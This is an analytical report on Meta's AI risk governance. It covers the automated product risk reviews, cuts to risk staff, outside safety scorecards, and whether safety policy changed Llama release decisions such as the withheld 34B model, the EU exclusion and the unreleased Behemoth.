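A slide obtained by NPR described the new process. A product team completes a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision", in which an AI-driven system lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. Before launching, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer do so by default. Allyn and Bond wrote that the product team would decide whether to ask for a manual review.

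The automated process would cover important updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features, and changes to how people share content. Meta was also considering automating reviews in more sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", its term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods.

Meta made separate arrangements for the European Union, where online platforms face stricter rules. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make and oversee decisions about products and user data in the EU. Allyn and Bond suggested that this might partly shield European users from the changes. However, the announcement was about who would be in charge, and staff in Ireland could still use automated tools.

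Krieger, the former director of Responsible Innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". His objection would apply even if the software worked perfectly, because it depends on the team's answers. If a team doesn't realise that a feature could help someone stalk another user, it may describe the feature as routine, and the software may then not send it for human review.

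Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thought automated systems could reduce duplicated work, and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI because "humans can only do so much". But she also wanted people to check the systems.

### Meta's reply

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions on projects people had not assessed. This is compatible with the 90% figure. If Meta automated 90% of 1,400 reviews a month, people would still handle 140, and many of the other 1,260 could be minor changes. The strength of Meta's reply depends on how it defines "low-risk" and who applies the definition. If the product team's own answers decide whether a project counts as low-risk, Meta has not addressed Krieger's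 objection.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, said in an online discussion with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that NPR had made "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". But he confirmed that product teams would complete a questionnaire and receive an automated response listing risks and the steps to take before launch.

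Sherman said that people write the rules in advance and the system applies them. He said the system could, for example, apply rules on deleting data to a new product before a final human review. A person would step in if the system found a problem or if the rules did not cover some part of the project.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a decision. A rule that a product must delete a user's data within a set time of a request requires little judgement, so software may well apply it more reliably than a tired reviewer. Deciding which rules matter for an unfamiliar product requires more, and the system does some of this when it turns a team's answers into a list of risks. Sherman's statement is fair if he meant that people remain responsible for the rules, but it would be misleading if readers took it to mean that a person looks at every project before launch.

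Sherman also listed AI governance among the first areas for the new process, along with privacy, youth protection, and safety and security. This supports NPR's account of how widely Meta planned to use the process. But "AI governance" is a broad term and might refer to compliance with AI laws rather than tests for dangerous abilities.

### Job cuts and the Risk Review programme

In an October 2025 memo, Protti told staff in Meta's risk organisation that the company was eliminating jobs there because technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, 2025). The memo did not say how many jobs. *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025), citing New York Times reporting, put the number at more than 100 and said that most of those affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. The new division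 of work matched the one Meta had described to NPR, in which AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later, while people would still review products with high or novel risks.

CPO Magazine reported that the cuts also included many staff responsible for AI safety. Those cuts would be more relevant to Llama than the cuts to privacy and integrity reviewers, but the evidence for them is weaker. CPO Magazine dated Protti's memo to 29 October, six days after other outlets had reported it, so its account may contain other errors.

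Protti presented the cuts as a result of successful automation. He wrote that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process had made compliance more accurate and reliable. The Week attributed the cuts to executives' frustration with the risk team for slowing down products, which fits the complaints Huang had described earlier in the year. Both explanations could be true, since executives who find reviews slow have good reason to automate them.

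By March 2026, Meta had expanded its Privacy Review into a programme called Risk Review, which also covers safety and security. Protti explained in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI fills in documents, finds the requirements that apply to a product, and scans proposals and code for problems during development. In most cases AI does "a first pass", while experts check for accuracy, oversee the system and concentrate on new or difficult cases.

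Protti did not say whether experts check every result or only a sample. Checking every result would take a lot of work. Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives the current average as 1,800 reviews a month, 50% more than in January 2024, and Meta has had fewer reviewers since the cuts. Protti wrote that "the results are clear", but he gave no error rate or audit findings.

### How far to trust the leaks and the unnamed staff

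The slide and announcements that NPR saw described a process Meta was still introducing, so they are good evidence of what Meta planned but weaker evidence of what it went on to do. The person who leaked them may also have chosen the most worrying ones. NPR's readers saw only short quotations, so they can't check how much context was missing.

Meta's own statements have since confirmed much of the account. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the automated response. In 2026, Protti wrote that he wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", very close to the leaked slide's description of human review. According to Allyn and Bond, Protti had also used the 90% figure in an internal post in March 2025. The post is strong evidence that Meta planned for that figure, but it doesn't show what share of reviews Meta went on to automate. The claim about AI safety has less support,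 since Allyn and Bond described it only as something Meta was considering.

NPR also quoted a former executive, another former employee, and a current employee familiar with the reviews, all unnamed. The two former staff said they feared retaliation, and the current employee did not have permission to speak publicly. The former executive argued that launching more products with less scrutiny creates higher risks, an argument readers can judge without knowing who made it. Readers need to trust the current employee more, because this person was NPR's source for how the rollout was progressing in April and May. Someone close to the reviews would know this, but might also resent a system that could replace reviewers, and Meta cut such jobs five months later.

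None of the three gave NPR an example of a harmful change that the automated system had approved. This is unsurprising so early in the rollout, but it means their warnings were predictions. Krieger's criticism is easier to weigh because he gave his name and former job, but he left Meta in 2022, so he could not have seen the new system in use from the inside.

The evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025), for example, mostly repeated NPR's reporting, and several articles on the October cuts repeated Business Insider or the New York Times. Statements by Meta's own representatives also call for caution, because Sherman and Protti were defending a programme they helped to run and knew far more about its results than they published.

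### Whether the reviews governed Llama's weights

All of this reporting is about Meta's products and their features. Allyn and Bond did not describe a decision to publish Llama's weights, and neither did Protti in his account of Risk Review. Linking the automated reviews to Llama's approval would require separate evidence, such as an internal record of a Llama model going through the process.

At least part of a Llama release plausibly went through a product review. The FTC's requirement covers every new or modified product, service or practice, which is broad enough to include a language model. Meta's job advertisement for a *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product* describes leading privacy reviews for AI products and features. The Meta AI assistant is clearly such a product, but Meta could review it without reviewing the decision to publish the weights of the model behind it.

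When people ran Meta's privacy reviews, the company gave them eight expectations to apply, such as collecting little data, deleting it on time, being open with users and protecting vulnerable groups. If a Llama model did go through one of these reviews, the expectations might have led reviewers to ask about personal information in its training data. But a model could meet all eight and still help someone plan a biological attack. Under the Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team was responsible for judging that risk.

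The dates also limit what automation could have changed.

| Release | Responsible AI team | Product reviews at the time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 (2023) | In place, with some layoffs that year | Run mainly by people |
| Llama 3 to 3.3 (2024) | Broken up in November 2023 | Run mainly by people |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Broken up | Automation beginning |
| Muse Spark (April 2026, for comparison) | Broken up | AI does the first pass in most cases |

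Meta released six of the seven Llama versions before the rollout that NPR described. Llama 4 came out while the rollout was still speeding up, so Meta probably did most of any product review of it under the older system. The decision to give product teams the final say came earlier in 2025 and could have affected Llama 4, but the post that Huang described was about privacy risks.

The automated process would be a poor fit for open weights if Meta used it for a future release. Meta audits some automated decisions afterwards, which works for an Instagram feature because Meta can change or withdraw it. An audit that found a mistake in the approval of open weights would come too late, because Meta can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Meta also sends some new AI products to senior experts and turns their decisions into requirements for later products, according to its *Privacy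 progress update*. This is efficient for a rule about deleting data, which changes little between products, but a judgement that one model is safe to publish may be wrong for a more capable successor.

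## What outside scorecards found

Leaks and company statements reveal only part of how Meta makes decisions, so several outside groups have graded the company mostly on what it published. They measured how good its written safety policy is, how much it discloses about its models, and whether it kept its promises. A good mark on one of these is weak evidence about the others, because a company can write a strict policy and ignore it, or publish every detail of a careless release.

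*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written policies of 12 companies. Stanford CRFM graded Meta's disclosure about Llama 4 for its Foundation Model Transparency Index. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept their 2023 promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives letter grades that combine written policies, disclosure and kept promises with other matters, such as privacy and military use.

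| Scorecard | What it measures | Most relevant models | Meta's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Written policy | Llama 4 | 21%, fourth of 12 |
| Stanford CRFM | Disclosure | Llama 4 | 5 of 20 points on training data |
| Wang and colleagues | Promises kept | Llama 2 to Llama 3.3 | At least 60%, among the top six of 16 |
| Future of Life Institute | A mixture | Probably Muse Spark | D+, fourth of nine |

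None of these methods can show whether a policy changed a release decision.

### How good the written policy was

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and grouped them into four areas of equal weight. They scored each company on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. For Meta, they graded the original Frontier AI Framework, the version in force when Llama 4 came out.

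| Area | Meta | Median | Highest | Meta's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 3rd |
| Setting limits and measuring risk | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 2nd |
| Reducing risk | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 7th |
| Governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 9th |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 4th |

The total of 21% is low, but no company scored above 34%. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that the AI industry does not yet meet. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

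Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the 12, because it published threat scenarios and committed to mapping how each catastrophe could come about. It also had the highest score, 63%, for its plans to look for new risks after release. In governance, it scored zero for board oversight, internal audit and encouraging staff to speak up. It scored 75% for its procedure for approving or stopping a model, although the framework does not name who decides.

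One criterion that counts toward the total score is risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. To do well, a company must state a tolerance for every area of risk, but it may do so in words, for example by describing a scenario. Meta's framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", one of which is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 75% on this criterion, the score for substantial detail with minor gaps, and no company scored higher.

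Two related criteria require numbers. Meta scored 10% for attaching probabilities to its scenarios, because it had only expressed a hope that research on measuring risks would improve, and 0% for a fully numerical tolerance. Together with the original 75%, these scores average 28%, which counts for four-fifths of the mark for setting a tolerance. The other fifth depends on how the company arrived at its tolerance. Meta scored zero on that, so its mark fell to 22%. Once the other weights are applied, the original 75% contributes about 1.75 of Meta's 21 points.

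The 75% score seems generous. Meta's list of catastrophes covers outcomes any company would want to avoid, but it doesn't specify how likely one would have to be before Meta withheld a model. The low scores for the two numerical criteria partly correct for this.

Another criterion covers a company's commitment to halt development or deployment if its protections prove inadequate. Meta scored 50%, tied with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for the highest score. The researchers thought Meta had clearly committed to stopping, but they objected to the framework's "uniquely enable" test, which depends on what other models can do. This criterion is worth at most 3.25 points out of 100, so a company could get a good total with a weak commitment to stop.

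The study also takes little account of open weights, since none of its 65 criteria is specifically about publishing them. Meta scored 75% for stating how tightly it would restrict access at each level of risk, such as by limiting a critical model to a small number of experts. Those restrictions offer no protection once Meta has rated a model moderate and published it. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta commits to stress-testing its protections only for "models that are not being considered for external release", which, taken literally, leaves out every Llama release.

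Meta ranked fourth, one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The middle of the scale moves in steps of 25%, so a different judgement on one heavily weighted criterion could reverse their order. On another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their narrower focus on written commitments, since other assessors also count safety research and model cards. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which ranked just above Meta, write its framework.

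The graders assessed the promises in the framework, not Meta's conduct, so their score cannot show whether Meta followed the policy for Llama 4. They also concluded that policies of this kind are often too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or check whether it kept its commitments. This matters legally because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation, and it would be hard to prove that Meta had broken a rule that depends on the word "significant".

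### How much Meta disclosed about Llama 4

Stanford CRFM gives a model one point for each specified piece of information its developer has published. Llama 4 earned 5 of 20 points on training data. Meta got credit for disclosing how it acquired data, how much it used, which of its products supplied user data, how it notifies those users, and how website owners can block its web crawler.

These disclosures show a large change in Meta's training data since Llama 2, which it trained on two trillion tokens with no data from its own users. It trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion, including public posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant.

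Meta scored zero out of three on explaining how it had processed the data. This is the most important gap for safety, because filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few protections that people who download the weights cannot simply switch off. The Llama 2 paper says that Meta did very little filtering and explains why. Stanford CRFM found no comparable information for Llama 4, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta removed technical material on weapons.

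Meta also scored zero for disclosure about the people who wrote or labelled examples for Llama 4, their instructions, and their pay. The Llama 2 paper had described the topics and attack methods that Meta asked annotators to cover. Meta told the public less about both filtering and annotation for the later model, although by then it had a policy on catastrophic risk.

Meta scored zero on some indicators even though it had published relevant figures. It reported that training Maverick took 2.38 million hours of processor time, on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. Stanford CRFM gave no point for energy use because a watt is a unit of power, not energy. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1,670 megawatt-hours, a reasonable upper estimate for the chips alone. Meta also received no point for computing power, because it reported processor hours and the index requires the number of calculations.

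Small differences in wording can therefore decide whether the same disclosure earns a point, so comparing totals from different editions of the index requires caution. It is safer to compare what Meta published about each model on a particular subject, such as filtering.

A developer could get a perfect score without having behaved well. For example, the index gives a point for disclosing data workers' pay and working conditions, but a developer can also earn that point by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. This is a sensible way to measure openness, but someone who wants to know whether a model is safe needs to read the disclosures as well as the score.

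### Whether Meta kept its White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence only in material that 16 companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. That cut-off came a few weeks after Llama 3.3's release but before the Frontier AI Framework and Llama 4.

Meta scored at least 60%, or 18 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and the average was 53%. The six highest-scoring companies, including Meta, were the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They may have been better at keeping their promises, but large AI developers also publish more documents in which researchers can find evidence.

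Meta's clearest failure was on the security of model weights, for which it scored zero, as did ten other companies. The commitment was to protect the weights against cyberattack, detect insider threats, and restrict access to staff who need it. The score looks bad for a company whose first Llama model leaked, but it may be too harsh, because Meta had described measures of all three kinds in its 2023 submission to the UK government.

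Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when they found no relevant document and when a document contained too little evidence, so they may have missed the submission or read it and found it insufficient. Either way, the score does not mean Meta left its weights unprotected. They acknowledge that companies may have security reasons for saying little.

Yes-or-no scoring can hide differences between the tests that companies report. Meta's exercise with 350 red-teamers could earn the same point as a much smaller one at another company. One indicator covers reports on adversarial testing "used to determine appropriateness of deployment", which comes close to asking whether testing affected a release. But a company can earn that point by describing such tests, without showing that a bad result would have stopped the release.

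The study is also relevant to which Llama models the commitments covered. The commitments originally applied to models more powerful than any on the market. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own most advanced model. If the change also applied to Meta, the commitments would have covered the largest Llama 3 and 3.1 models, whether or not they were more powerful than GPT-4.

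Meta could have earned its score without changing its practices, since it had said the commitments matched what it already did. Wang and colleagues recognised this general problem and recommended that companies report on their actions six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments had changed their behaviour. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the 2023 promises, so the researchers had to reconstruct what happened from documents that companies had written for other purposes.

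### Meta's grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators and gave it to seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

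The table compares these results with two earlier editions. The 2024 grades come from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the later grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | F (0.65) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Place | 6th of 6 | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | C− |
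| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D+ |
| Governance | D− | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D− |

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in large part because the scores of xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai fell. Meta's Winter 2025 score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth in Summer 2026, when both companies scored well below that.

The grades for safety frameworks and risk assessment are more informative because they separate Meta's written policies from its testing. Meta received an F for its safety framework in the first edition, when it had no published framework. That grade rose after Meta published one in 2025, and again after it replaced that policy in 2026. Its grade for risk assessment, which covers testing of a company's flagship model, began and ended at D+.

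Meta's grade for risk assessment fell to a D in the edition that followed Llama 4, which is consistent with how little Meta disclosed about that model. But the drop is weak evidence that testing got worse, because it was a single step on a scale based on a few experts' judgement.

By June 2026, Muse Spark was Meta's flagship, so the latest comments on testing are probably about that model. The reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external evaluations than before, but noted that it had not tested for manipulation. They also found that no company had run an uplift trial with human participants on the flagship models in the index. Meta had run two such trials for Llama 3.1, so in this respect its reported testing was weaker in 2026 than in 2024, although the newer model was more capable.

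The panel's reviewers praised the "strong threat modeling" in Meta's policy but thought it dealt inadequately with chemical and biological risks, and criticised it for giving the board no power over deployment. One comment described the thresholds as undisclosed. That seems overstated, because the 2026 framework gives example pass marks for some tests, though Meta has not committed to using those exact numbers.

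The praise for threat modelling is similar to the high score from Stelling and colleagues, but the two assessments are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its safety framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel decided the grades.

Some of the index has little to do with releasing Llama. A reviewer grading current harms cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots. The institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use to this area in 2026, so the D+ and the later D− are not directly comparable. One indicator in the area that matters for Llama is whether a developer prevents people from using fine-tuning to disable its safeguards. A company that publishes weights can hardly do this, however good its other safety work is.

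The institute's own aims also affect what it counts. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Supporting the ban is a political position, and a company could reject it and still test its models carefully. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which Meta and four others did. The survey lets companies supply information missing from their public documents, but the institute says it cannot independently verify their answers.

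If Meta had ignored its framework when it released a Llama model, outsiders would probably learn of it from an employee. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company, and by suppressing dissent in other cases. A lack of staff complaints about a Llama release is therefore weak evidence that Meta followed its framework.

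The institute also named Meta among four companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had created a lasting alternative. This criticism is only partly fair to Meta, because the 2026 framework softened the consequence of a high rating but also made that rating easier to reach. How much the change weakened Meta's commitment depends on how strictly the company would have applied the old rule.

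## Release decisions that safety policy may have changed

Meta's release decisions are the best guide to how strictly it applies its safety rules. It held back one size of Llama 2, promised to evaluate its largest Llama 3 model before deciding whether to release it, kept some models from developers in the European Union, and announced a very large Llama 4 model that it never released. Safety policy could have influenced any of these decisions.

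### Three tests for visible influence

A safety policy visibly influenced a release if three conditions are met. First, the rule or safety test must have existed before the decision, because a company can always write a policy afterwards to fit what it did. Second, Meta must have delayed, limited or altered the release. Third, Meta must have attributed the change to safety, or there must be other good evidence that safety was the reason, because companies also hold back products that work badly or might break the law.

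| Case | Did a safety rule or test come first? | Did Meta change the release? | Does the evidence point to safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 34B (July 2023) | Partly: red teaming was normal practice, but had no stated pass mark | Yes, it withheld this size | Yes, by Meta's own account |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Yes: Meta had promised to evaluate it first | No sign of a change | Not applicable |
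| EU exclusion (from September 2024) | No relevant safety rule is public | Yes, it withheld the licence | No, Meta blamed regulation |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | Yes: the Frontier AI Framework | Yes, it never released the model | No, press reports blame weak performance |

The tests are meant to show whether Meta ever changed its plans for publishing a model, so ordinary safety training, which is part of building the model, does not count here as altering a release. Meta fine-tuned the chat models of every generation from Llama 2 onwards, so they would all pass if fine-tuning counted. Excluding training is a little harsh on Meta, because much of a good policy's effect comes during training. For example, Meta removed duplicates from the training data for Llama 3.1 405B and repeated the data fewer times so that the model would memorise less personal information.

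The tests can also miss a safety delay that Meta told no one about, or wrongly count a delay that Meta blamed on safety but that had a more embarrassing cause.

### The missing size of Llama 2

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes and released three. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they were delaying the 34-billion-parameter (34B) model "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". They described all the 34B variants as unreleased, so the delay covered the base model as well as the chat model. Training the 34B model took about 1.04 million hours of processor time, nearly a third of the total for the family.

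The 34B chat model had mixed results on Meta's other safety tests. Its violation rate was 4.45%, the highest of the four sizes and slightly above Falcon's 3.88%. It did well on the automatic benchmarks, where it gave truthful and informative answers 67.2% of the time, the best result of the four sizes, and produced almost no toxic text.

Touvron and colleagues did not treat such scores as a substitute for red teaming. They called safety a "long-tail issue", meaning that even very rare failures can cause noticeable problems, and thought testers could find patterns that good average scores would hide. Holding back a model that had not had enough red teaming fits this view.

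There are other possible explanations. The higher violation rate may have worried Meta more than it admitted. Mathematics may also have been a concern, because the 34B base model scored 24.2 against 28.7 for the 13B one, though it was clearly better on MMLU, the broad knowledge test. But there is some support for the stated explanation. The power limits in the paper suggest that Meta trained the 34B model on a different computing cluster from the other sizes, so it may have finished later, which would have left the testers less time.

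The delay did little to protect the public from a determined attacker, because Meta released the more capable 70B model on the same day, and anyone who wanted to strip out the refusals and misuse a model would have chosen that one. More red teaming would mainly have given ordinary users of the 34B chat model fewer bad answers. The delay also did Meta relatively little harm, since most developers could use the next size up or down.

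Meta does not appear to have ever released the general-purpose 34B model. LLM Reference's catalogue entry, *Llama 2 34B (Unreleased)*, still lists it as unreleased and describes it as having failed to meet expectations on safety, whereas Touvron and colleagues reported that it had not been tested enough, not that it had failed a test. In August 2023, about five weeks after announcing the delay, Meta published a descendant of the model, the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, which is a programming model built from Llama 2. Meta never explained what had happened to the original.

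This is still the clearest case of safety work changing a Llama release. It came three days before Meta signed the White House commitments and more than 18 months before the Frontier AI Framework, so it is evidence about how the Llama 2 team worked but can't show that either policy was effective.

### The 405B model and its risk studies

The 405B model is the best candidate for a release that depended on evaluation results, because Meta had promised in April 2024 to evaluate it before deciding on its release. When Meta reported no meaningful uplift and published the weights that July, it did not mention any condition the results had to meet or any delay to wait for them.

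Meta seems to have been well into preparing the launch before the results were public. On 17 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta planned to release a larger, text-only Llama 3 model soon and would make it available in the EU. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* reported that by launch day 25 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to offer the model through their own services. Arranging that many agreements probably takes weeks or months.

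Meta may have had the studies' results by June and gone ahead because they were reassuring. But it did not publish the studies' end dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the results informed the decision or arrived when reversing it would have been very awkward.

Mark Zuckerberg came closest to stating a rule in a letter published with the model. He argued that "the starting point when considering harm" should be a comparison with what people can already find quickly through a search engine. Meta had already used web search as the baseline for its weapons tests in April, so he did not invent this standard to justify the launch. But he did not suggest how much extra harm would have led Meta to keep the weights private.

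Meta also had a strong business case for releasing the 405B model. Platformer explained that outside developers would improve Meta's technology for free, and that a free model would undercut rivals who sold subscriptions. Meta reported no worrying result, so the release doesn't show whether one could have outweighed these benefits.

### Why Meta excluded developers in the European Union

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the EU or companies based there. Both Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the clause covers the whole release. The clause looks like an example of the restrictions by country that the Frontier AI Framework lists as a possible mitigation.

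The history of the clause suggests that it came from a dispute over data protection rather than from safety policy. Meta told Axios in July 2024, more than six months before it published the framework, that it would keep its next multimodal model out of the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the policy would apply to later multimodal models too. The problem was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, rather than the AI Act. Meta had announced in May that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, after sending users in the EU more than two billion notifications explaining how to opt out. In June, regulators ordered it to pause training on EU data, and a couple of weeks later they sent it dozens of questions.

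Meta first applied the exclusion to Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Its *Use Policy* for that version contains the same clause as the later one for Llama 4. At the launch, the blogger Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was blocking EU downloads of the vision models but still offered the two small text models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the policy for Llama 3.3 also contains the restriction. Llama 3.3 handles only text, so the clause had nothing to restrict, and Meta presumably copied it from the previous version.

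The exclusion would make little sense as a safety measure. Meta let EU developers use the 405B text model, which was much larger than the vision models it withheld. It also planned to offer the vision models in the UK, whose data protection law is nearly identical to the EU's, because it did not see the same uncertainty there.

The exceptions are just as hard to explain on safety grounds. Meta allows a company based outside the EU to have developers in its EU office work with the multimodal models, and to sell products containing them to European customers. An American company's engineers in Paris can therefore use weights that a French company can't. This arrangement makes more sense as a way to manage legal exposure, or perhaps to put pressure on regulators, than as a way to keep a dangerous model out of Europe.

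The exclusion did nothing for people whose posts Meta wanted to use in training, although one could argue that privacy is a safety concern too and that EU regulators were protecting people from a real harm. Meta gives no reason for the clause in either the Llama 4 policy or the FAQ, and it does not appear to have offered a new explanation since 2024, so regulation remains by far the most likely reason.

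The EU case shows how visible an outside constraint on a Llama release can be. Meta announced the restriction months in advance, gave a reason, wrote it into the licence and had downloads blocked. There is no similar public record of a risk threshold constraining a Llama release.

### What happened to Behemoth

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in the family, when it released Scout and Maverick in April 2025, two months after its Frontier AI Framework took effect. If Meta ever withheld a Llama model because of a risk threshold, Behemoth is the most likely one.

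Press reports attribute the delay of Llama 4 Behemoth to the model's quality. Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away* summarised a Wall Street Journal article, which said Meta had planned to launch Behemoth at a developer event in April, then postponed it to June, and later to "fall or later". Engineers were reportedly struggling to improve the model enough. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) added that Meta feared Behemoth would not live up to its earlier claims. Meta did not comment on the Journal's article and had never publicly committed to a date, according to Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025).

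In July 2025 the New York Times reported a similar story from its own sources. According to the summary in TechCrunch's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness — that may be changing*, Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of disappointing internal results, and testing reportedly stopped once the new Superintelligence Lab started work. The technology writer Siegler quoted another part of the Times article, which said senior members of the lab had discussed whether to abandon Behemoth and build a closed model instead. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it had never released everything it developed.

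Most of the coverage goes back to these two newspapers, both of which relied on unnamed sources. But they agree on the main point, and their explanation fits what else is known. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 benchmark results "were fudged a little bit". After those results, Meta had good reason to avoid launching another model that fell short of its advertised scores.

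Meta also had little to gain from hiding a safety reason, since caution is a more flattering explanation for a late model than poor performance. Zuckerberg was quick to mention safety when Meta delayed Muse in 2026. Meta said nothing similar about Behemoth, which is fairly good evidence that safety was not the main cause.

Behemoth could still have been capable enough to be dangerous. It disappointed Meta by comparison with the best closed models, but it may have been more capable than Maverick, which Meta released. It is also unclear whether the testing that stopped included tests for catastrophic risks. If it did, Meta may never have finished a risk determination for its most powerful Llama model.

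Meta does not appear to have released Behemoth as of October 2026. Understanding AI reported that Meta released no language models for about a year after Llama 4, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the model that ended the gap as a "clean break" from Llama. Meta doesn't seem to have formally cancelled Behemoth, but it has little apparent reason to release it now.

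### Two explanations for the missing evidence

No public evidence shows that the Frontier AI Framework changed a Llama release. This could be because the framework worked and no Llama model came near a threshold, or because the framework did not constrain Meta.

Suppose a reader initially thinks the framework is equally likely to have been effective or to have constrained nothing. A framework that constrained nothing would leave no evidence of any effect. Let p be the probability that an effective one would also have left none, either because the models were safe enough or because Meta dealt with any problem quietly. After seeing no evidence, the reader should put the probability that the framework was effective at p/(1 + p).

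| Chance that an effective framework leaves no trace (p) | Probability that the framework was effective |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% |

For Llama 4, p was probably high because Maverick did poorly in Meta's later hacking tests, though its biology scores make this less certain. If p was around 90%, the silence should barely change anyone's view. Llama 4 is also the only Llama generation that the framework could have governed. If Meta had released five generations under it, each with an independent 90% chance of leaving no trace, p would fall to 59% and the final probability to 37%. The silence would be even stronger evidence if the later models were more capable.

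The argument that the framework is effective therefore rests mostly on the models' limited capabilities. Llama 4 was behind the best reasoning models, and Behemoth disappointed its developers. A policy written for catastrophes should rarely stop a release, and one that stopped Scout would have been badly designed. The Llama 2 delay also shows that Meta was once willing to hold back a finished model because testing was incomplete, even though no policy required it.

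The case against the framework mostly concerns Meta itself. The company withheld models because of European regulators and apparently because of poor performance, so it was able to withhold one when it saw a reason. The only safety delay in the Llama line caused Meta little difficulty and came when it had two neighbouring sizes ready to publish. The framework's thresholds are not numerical, and Meta's own leadership decides whether a model meets them. Under those conditions, a company under pressure to launch could probably persuade itself to rate a borderline model as moderate without breaking any written rule.

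The pattern is weak evidence of how the framework would perform with a dangerous model. It is somewhat better evidence that, up to Llama 4, the framework did not require Meta to give up anything that outsiders could see.

### Records that would tell them apart

If Meta kept the risk records that the framework requires, it should have most of the evidence needed to determine whether safety policy changed its release decisions. The most useful records would show what happened before anyone outside the company knew about a decision.

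| Record | What it would contain if the framework constrained Meta | What it would contain if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Draft launch schedules for Llama 4 | Time for testing, and launch dates that depended on the results | Dates that moved only for performance or marketing |
| Test plans and scores | Cut-offs written down before the tests | No cut-offs, or cut-offs chosen after the scores came in |
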